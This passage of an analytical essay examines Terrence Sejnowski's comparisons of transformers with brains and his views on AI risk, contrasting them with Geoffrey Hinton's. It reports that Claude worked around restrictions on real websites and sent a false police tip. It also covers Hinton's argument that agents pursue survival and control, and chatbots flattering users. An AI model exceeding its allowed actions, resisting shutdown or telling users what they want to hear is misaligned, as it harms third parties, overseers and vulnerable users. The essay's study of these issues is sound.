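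| A long development | A childhood in which areas of the cortex mature in turn | Training has stages, but nothing much like a childhood |

Sejnowski's advice on goals, the addition with the most obvious consequences for safety, has held up well. He recommended adding reward-based learning to LLMs, and developers now use it heavily in post-training. His advice on memory has held up less well. He expected the next generation of LLMs to have the equivalent of a hippocampus, but engineers have given some assistants memory by having them save notes and add them to a later prompt, which works quite differently.

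### Waves in the cortex

A transformer can compare all the words in a sentence because they are all available to it at once, whereas a person hears them one at a time. Muller and colleagues suggest that waves of activity traveling across the cortex could help the brain make similar comparisons by keeping a record of the recent past.

When a monkey sees a small spot of light, activity spreads across its visual cortex like a ripple on a pond. The ripple's center corresponds to where the spot appeared, and its radius to how long ago. If the ripple moves at 0.2 millimeters per millisecond, for example, a radius of 4 millimeters means that the spot appeared 20 milliseconds earlier. When several spots appear, their ripples overlap, and the pattern depends on the order in which the spots appeared. The cortex would then lay out a sequence in time across space, as a transformer does.

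Muller and colleagues argue that a wave can cross the visual cortex without disrupting whatever else the cortex is processing, because fewer than 1% of the neurons in a patch of cortex fire as the wave passes. They say the wave therefore adjusts the neurons' response to new input without overwhelming it.

Simulations support the idea that waves can store a sequence. In *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023), Keller, Welling and colleagues built a recurrent network that produces waves and tested it on artificial memory tasks. It learned faster and made far fewer errors than similar networks without waves. This makes waves a plausible form of memory, but it doesn't establish that brains use them this way.

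A transformer stores a sequence and also relates its words to one another. A wave could preserve the order of "cat," "street" and "hot," but the brain would still need a way to work out which of them bears on "it." Muller and colleagues look for an answer in state-space models, newer networks that update a running internal state instead of comparing every pair of words. Some of these models have a regular pattern of connections that can also produce waves. Muller and colleagues leave open whether activity in these models has much in common with activity in the brain.

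Their proposal makes testable predictions. A neuron's response to a strong input should contain information about earlier inputs from elsewhere in the visual field, so researchers should be able to reconstruct those inputs from the current activity of a large population of neurons. Different parts of the cortex should contain heavily overlapping information. The voltages across neurons' membranes should contain more information about the past than their spikes, the brief pulses neurons send one another, and the relative timing of spikes should contain more than their rate.

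Confirming the first prediction wouldn't be enough, because almost any network with feedback keeps some trace of earlier inputs. It would be more telling if the trace reached more distant neurons later, with a delay that matched the speed of the wave.

### From milliseconds to hours

In *Thinking about thinking* (2025), an essay for The Transmitter, Sejnowski tries to explain how a listener can follow a lecture for an hour when a wave crosses the visual cortex in tens of milliseconds. He estimates that waves could maintain a memory for up to a minute by rehearsing it, and suggests that temporary changes in synapses could maintain it for longer than that.

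His proposed mechanism is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse changes strength when the neurons on either side of it repeatedly fire within about 10 milliseconds of each other. In slices of cortex, 50 or more pairings produce a lasting change, while fewer produce a change that fades over minutes or hours. Sejnowski proposes that this plasticity mainly supports temporary memories, although neuroscientists generally treat it as a way of forming long-term ones. Passing waves would supply the precise timing. The many small, changeable synapses would hold a temporary memory of the lecture, while the larger, more stable ones would keep older memories.

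If Sejnowski is right, following a lecture should change many small synapses, and most of the changes should fade within hours. Blocking these changes should make people or animals lose track of long sequences while leaving older memories intact. He doesn't propose a specific experiment, and tracking so many small synapses in a living human brain would be extremely hard.

Sejnowski presents this as an insight from transformers, but transformers and brains are less alike here. A transformer normally keeps its weights fixed while it reads and gets its context by rereading the text, whereas the brain, in his account, rewires itself slightly as it listens.

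### Training a model on a brain

Sejnowski would also like to use the methods behind LLMs to study the brain. Neuroscientists usually record neurons while an animal performs one simple task, and training a monkey for each new task can take months. He proposes recording the brain during natural behavior, along with eye movements, video and sound, and training a network to fill in missing stretches of the data. Researchers could then experiment on the resulting "large neurofoundation model" instead of an animal. He imagines that a model trained on recordings of a person's brain could be an "immortal generative version of that individual."

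As proof of principle, he cites Gerald Pao of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, who recorded from nearly all of the roughly 100,000 neurons in flies and zebrafish larvae. Pao used the recordings to build models whose behavior, Sejnowski says, was indistinguishable from that of the real animals. Immortality still seems a long way off, though. The models reproduced walking in the flies and escape from low oxygen in the fish, and Pao's method extracted a simplified map of causes instead of training anything like an LLM. A human brain also has 86 billion neurons, nearly a million times as many.

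Other groups have since built models much closer to his proposal. Weiler, in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, describes one by Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford, who recorded the visual cortex of mice watching action movies and built a model that can predict how the neurons will respond to new videos. In March 2026, Meta presented TRIBE v2 in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. The model predicts people's brain activity in response to video, sound and language, and its training data included more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people. According to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the measured activity on the cleanest data. A perfect match would be 1, although noise in the scans makes that impossible. The model's predictions also matched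 the average response of a new group of people better than most members' own responses did.

Neuroscientists disagree about the value of such predictions. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on the approach. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether these models can help explain the brain, and whether an explanation also requires a model of the body. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford's plan for a "digital twin" of the human brain, based on five years of new data, met similar doubts that month.

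Ellie Pavlick, who wrote *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) with Thomas Serre, stated the objection in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026): "You can't explain one black box with another black box." The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* compares the danger to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers produce a perfectly accurate but useless map as large as the empire.

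Accurate prediction can also hide important differences between models. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a test in which leading models designed images to make neurons in monkeys fire at chosen levels. The models had seemed equally good at predicting brain activity, but they performed differently on this harder test. At most one of several different models can be right about how the neurons work, so good predictions alone can't show which, if any, is right.

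The models are still useful because a researcher can change any part of one and see what happens, which is impossible in a living brain. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, recommends using AI models this way, as biologists use fruit flies. Sejnowski's proposal makes most sense as an inexpensive way to find promising experiments, which researchers then have to repeat on a real brain.

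### The case against the comparison

Some neuroscientists think comparing transformers with brains is misleading. The Transmitter's essay on the brain's lack of "exclusive rights" calls transformers "un-brain-like." They have no internal sense of time, so they label each word with its position. They also compensate for having no working memory of their own by taking in a longer text at every step. Their "attention" has little to do with what most psychologists mean by the word, which is concentrating on some things at the expense of others. Mac Shine, a systems neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, told Quanta Magazine that it makes more sense to think of neural networks as a "really different information-processing object."

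Sejnowski accepts some of this criticism. He and his co-authors note that self-attention differs from attention in neuroscience, and they claim only that brains and transformers may share a principle while using different mechanisms. The critics' points about mechanism don't refute that claim, but they make it harder to say what the shared principle is.

Sejnowski still looks to brains for proof of what is possible, and he told UC San Diego that the past decade has vindicated the intuition that nature is "the only game in town." The history only partly supports this view. The visual cortex inspired the networks that transformed image recognition, and experiments on animal learning inspired temporal difference learning. But engineers developed self-attention to improve machine translation, and Sejnowski looked for it in the brain afterward.

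## Why Sejnowski is not alarmed by AI, and what he would regulate

Sejnowski's trust in nature's solutions also helps explain why AI doesn't frighten him. "I'm actually an optimist," he said in an interview for CXOTalk's *AI, Deep Learning, and the Future of Work*, though he expects the problems to be hard and slow to sort out. In the same interview he called AI in some ways already superintelligent, because it can take in more knowledge than any one person. He also expects unforeseen harm, and points out that the idealists who built the early internet didn't predict fake news or echo chambers.

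In his book, published in October 2024, Sejnowski rejects the idea of a moratorium on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In a passage that appears in Built In's *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?*, he replies that nobody expects an evil superintelligence within six months, and that other countries would continue the research. The first point misses the purpose of the pause, which was to give developers time to agree on safety measures.

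He seems not to have changed his mind since. In its description of his May 2026 interview, *Is ChatGPT Conscious?* (2026), the show Eye On A.I. calls ChatGPT an alien intelligence that poses no threat to humanity, although that wording is the show's rather than his.

### No goals of its own

Sejnowski told CXOTalk that neural networks have no intrinsic goals, so people have to supply them. He added that ChatGPT "goes blank" when the user stops typing, whereas a person left alone keeps planning and remembering. If a model has no goals of its own, it has no motive to seize power or resist being switched off.

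A goal that people supply can still do harm. Sejnowski's example is face recognition, which was much more accurate on white faces than on black ones because the training sets had far fewer black faces. Engineers can make fairness a second goal, but then they have to decide how much it counts. Suppose program A scores 95 for performance and 60 for fairness, while program B scores 90 for both. A wins 91.5 to 90 if performance makes up 90% of the total, but B wins 90 to 77.5 if the two count equally. Sejnowski says people make such trade-offs all the time without noticing, but with AI they have to make them explicitly.

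### Learning from crashes

He often compares today's AI to the Wright brothers' first airplane. He told CXOTalk that the hardest part of making aviation safe was learning to control the plane so that it didn't crash. He thinks AI is going through the same process now and may need 10 or 20 years, compared with 100 for aviation.

The comparison with aviation suits biased face recognition much better than loss of control. Aviation became very safe, which is a fair reason not to panic over early faults. But Sejnowski also wrote in 2022 that flight control was "gradually refined by crashes." That works only if people survive the crashes and can ground the remaining planes. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that either would be true of AI, and an airplane also can't copy itself or mislead an inspector.

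### Hallucination

When a model hallucinates, it makes something up, sometimes with references that don't exist. Sejnowski told the Salk Institute that this is "a technical problem" and that our sole evidence for a solution is nature's success in finding one. He suggests adding a layer to LLMs that checks their claims against sources.

He used this argument for vision in the 1980s, and we can't predict from it how long a solution will take. It's also weaker here because nature hasn't fully solved the problem. Sejnowski himself says people fill gaps in their memories with invented details. According to the description of the Eye On A.I. episode, he now sees hallucination as the flip side of creativity and no longer as a flaw to engineer away. The two views are compatible if the aim is to control when a model invents things, since a novelist wants invention but a patient asking about a dose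 doesn't. A perfectly accurate model could still help someone do something terrible.

### Rules and treaties

Sejnowski told the Salk Institute that all technologies can do good or harm, so countries need rules that set boundaries and treaties with one another, and schools need to teach what behavior is acceptable. He doesn't say there what a treaty should forbid or how countries would check compliance. He is more specific about everyday problems. He wants developers to curate their training data, and he wants better ways to trace where information came from. He also told CXOTalk that fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training, doesn't completely erase a person's data from a model, which makes the "right to be forgotten" a legal and ethical problem as well as a technical one.

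His support for treaties is hard to reconcile with his case against a moratorium. If a pause would fail because other countries would continue their research, that's a reason to negotiate with them. In the book passage, he also predicts that in the next global conflict, swarms of autonomous drones will fly beside human pilots, jamming signals and launching airstrikes. He offers this as a reason not to stop research, but such drones are also an obvious subject for a treaty. Such agreements can take a long time. Countries signed the Chicago Convention, the basis of international civil aviation law, in 1944, 41 years after the Wright brothers' first flight.

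### Jobs and the diagnosis example

"In the short run, you're not going to lose your job," Sejnowski told CXOTalk, but he said the job will change. He expects workers to need perhaps 100 hours of training with the new tools. He describes medical software that writes up a consultation so the doctor can look at the patient instead of a screen.

His favorite evidence is a study of skin lesions in which, he says, an AI and expert doctors were equally accurate, and doctors who used the AI did better than either. His figures vary slightly between interviews, but he told CXOTalk that the study appeared in *Nature*, which suggests he means *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017), by Andre Esteva and colleagues, who trained a network on 129,450 images. The network matched 21 dermatologists at telling cancerous lesions from benign ones, but no doctor in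 the study used the AI.

The combined result seems to come from *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2016), by Dayong Wang and colleagues, which is about a different disease. In that study, a network and a pathologist examined the same lymph node images.

| | AI alone | Doctor alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sejnowski to the Salk Institute | 92% | 92% | 98% |
| Sejnowski to CXOTalk | about 90% | about 90% | 98% |
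| Skin lesions, sorted into three broad classes (2017) | 72% | 66% | Not tested |
| Lymph nodes (2016) | 0.925 | 0.966 | 0.995 |

Each lymph node score is the probability of ranking a randomly chosen image with cancer above one without it, not the percentage of correct diagnoses. The researchers themselves combined the two sets of judgments, so the result doesn't show what happens when a doctor sees the AI's opinion and has to decide whether to trust it.

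Philipp Tschandl and colleagues did test that, in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). Seeing the AI's probabilities raised people's diagnostic accuracy from 63.6% to 77%, but a faulty AI misled even the experts. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, is more worrying for Sejnowski's argument. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, the case for keeping a doctor involved gets weaker as the AI improves.

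In 2016, Hinton advised that people stop training radiologists because he expected deep learning to outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Hospitals still need plenty of radiologists, so Sejnowski's caution about the short run has proved more accurate. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarizes Hinton's longer-term view, which is that AI may help some workers at first but will eventually replace intellectual labor as machines replaced physical labor. Sejnowski's remark about the short run doesn't rule that out.

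### The disagreement with Hinton

Sejnowski and Hinton invented the Boltzmann machine together, but they now disagree about where their work is leading. Fortune reports that Hinton sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity once superintelligence exists. His estimate is a personal judgment, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it.

In 2023 Hinton said that his dispute over existential risk with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, was all about whether ChatGPT understands what it says, and that he thinks it does (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?*, 2023). That question doesn't explain Hinton's disagreement with Sejnowski, because Sejnowski told CXOTalk that predicting the next word requires understanding what the sentence means.

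Hinton and Sejnowski differ more about how much time there is. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and that people might not have enough time to learn to live safely with superintelligence. Sejnowski told CXOTalk that the next breakthrough would probably be self-generated thought, which was probably decades away. Models that reason at length before answering have arrived much sooner, although he was thinking of a mind that stays active when nobody is using it.

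Sejnowski and Hinton also differ about control. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes Hinton's challenge to name a case of something dumber controlling something smarter. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, Hinton gave an example himself, a baby and its mother, and proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. Sejnowski says we should "treat the LLM like a child" and correct it when it misbehaves. Both men want to give AI good values through training, but Sejnowski casts us as the parents, while Hinton casts us as the babies. Correcting a child works because parents start out stronger and better informed. If AI quickly surpasses us, Hinton's version would fit our situation better.

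Sejnowski and Hinton agree that AI needs rules. Hinton thinks regulation is moving too slowly and wants the United States and China to cooperate on existential threats, according to Digital Watch.

### When people supply the goals

At the same conference, Hinton said that any smart AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Both are useful for almost any task, so it makes little difference whether the original goal came from the machine or from a person. This directly counters Sejnowski's argument that AI has no goals of its own. But it's a prediction about very capable systems, and a model might learn to respect limits on how it pursues a task.

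Sejnowski also undercuts his own argument. He writes in his 2022 paper that LLMs "do not have their own agendas," but in the same passage he recommends giving them goals. He then discusses the brain systems that keep an animal alive as part of what autonomy requires. His reassurance therefore applies to the LLMs of 2022, not to the autonomous machines he'd like to see.

By 2026, AI agents could work for hours without a new prompt. In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions its model Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, a small version of the model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but the police called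 the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

These cases fit Sejnowski's premise that people supply the goals, and they don't show that Claude had an agenda of its own or wanted power. But they make the premise much less comforting, because a model can cause trouble outside the laboratory simply by pursuing its task.

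### The Mirror of Erised

The mirror hypothesis suggests that LLMs could be dangerous even without superintelligence or goals. When Sejnowski compared them to the Mirror of Erised, he quoted the warning from the Harry Potter book: "Men have wasted away before it, entranced by what they have seen." According to the passage, others have gone mad. He told the Salk Institute that ChatGPT "starts mirroring you" and gives you what you expect or want to hear.

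Yet he is hopeful about using chatbots for company and therapy. He told CXOTalk that most people in one study preferred an AI psychiatrist to a human one, and said an AI would respond objectively and without judging. But a chatbot that mirrors its users by telling them what they want to hear isn't objective. He also praised the film *Her*, about a lonely man whose digital assistant lifts his mood, as a remarkably accurate picture of what is happening now. In the film, the man falls in love with the assistant and learns that it also loves 641 other people before it leaves him.

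Therapy chatbots can help. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 210 adults either used a chatbot built for therapy or joined a waiting list. Symptoms fell by 51% on average among the users with depression. The trial didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist, and most chatbots that people confide in weren't built for therapy.

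In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues ran eight general-purpose models through 16 scripted conversations with a user sliding into delusion. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never offered one. Scripted conversations can't show how often this happens to real people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, used an AI classifier on 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them than to others, as the Erised comparison would predict.

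Dependence is harder to measure. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks and randomly assigned them a text or voice version and a type of conversation. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led people to use it more.

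The evidence that flattery causes harm is stronger. The sycophancy paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how flattering replies about personal conflicts affect people, in two experiments with 1,604 participants. Those who received flattering replies became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

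Sejnowski's advice to give ChatGPT a persona may work for someone who wants a second opinion, but a person with a delusion is unlikely to ask it to play a skeptic. Protecting that person depends on how the developer has trained the model to behave by default, which the rules Sejnowski favors could cover.
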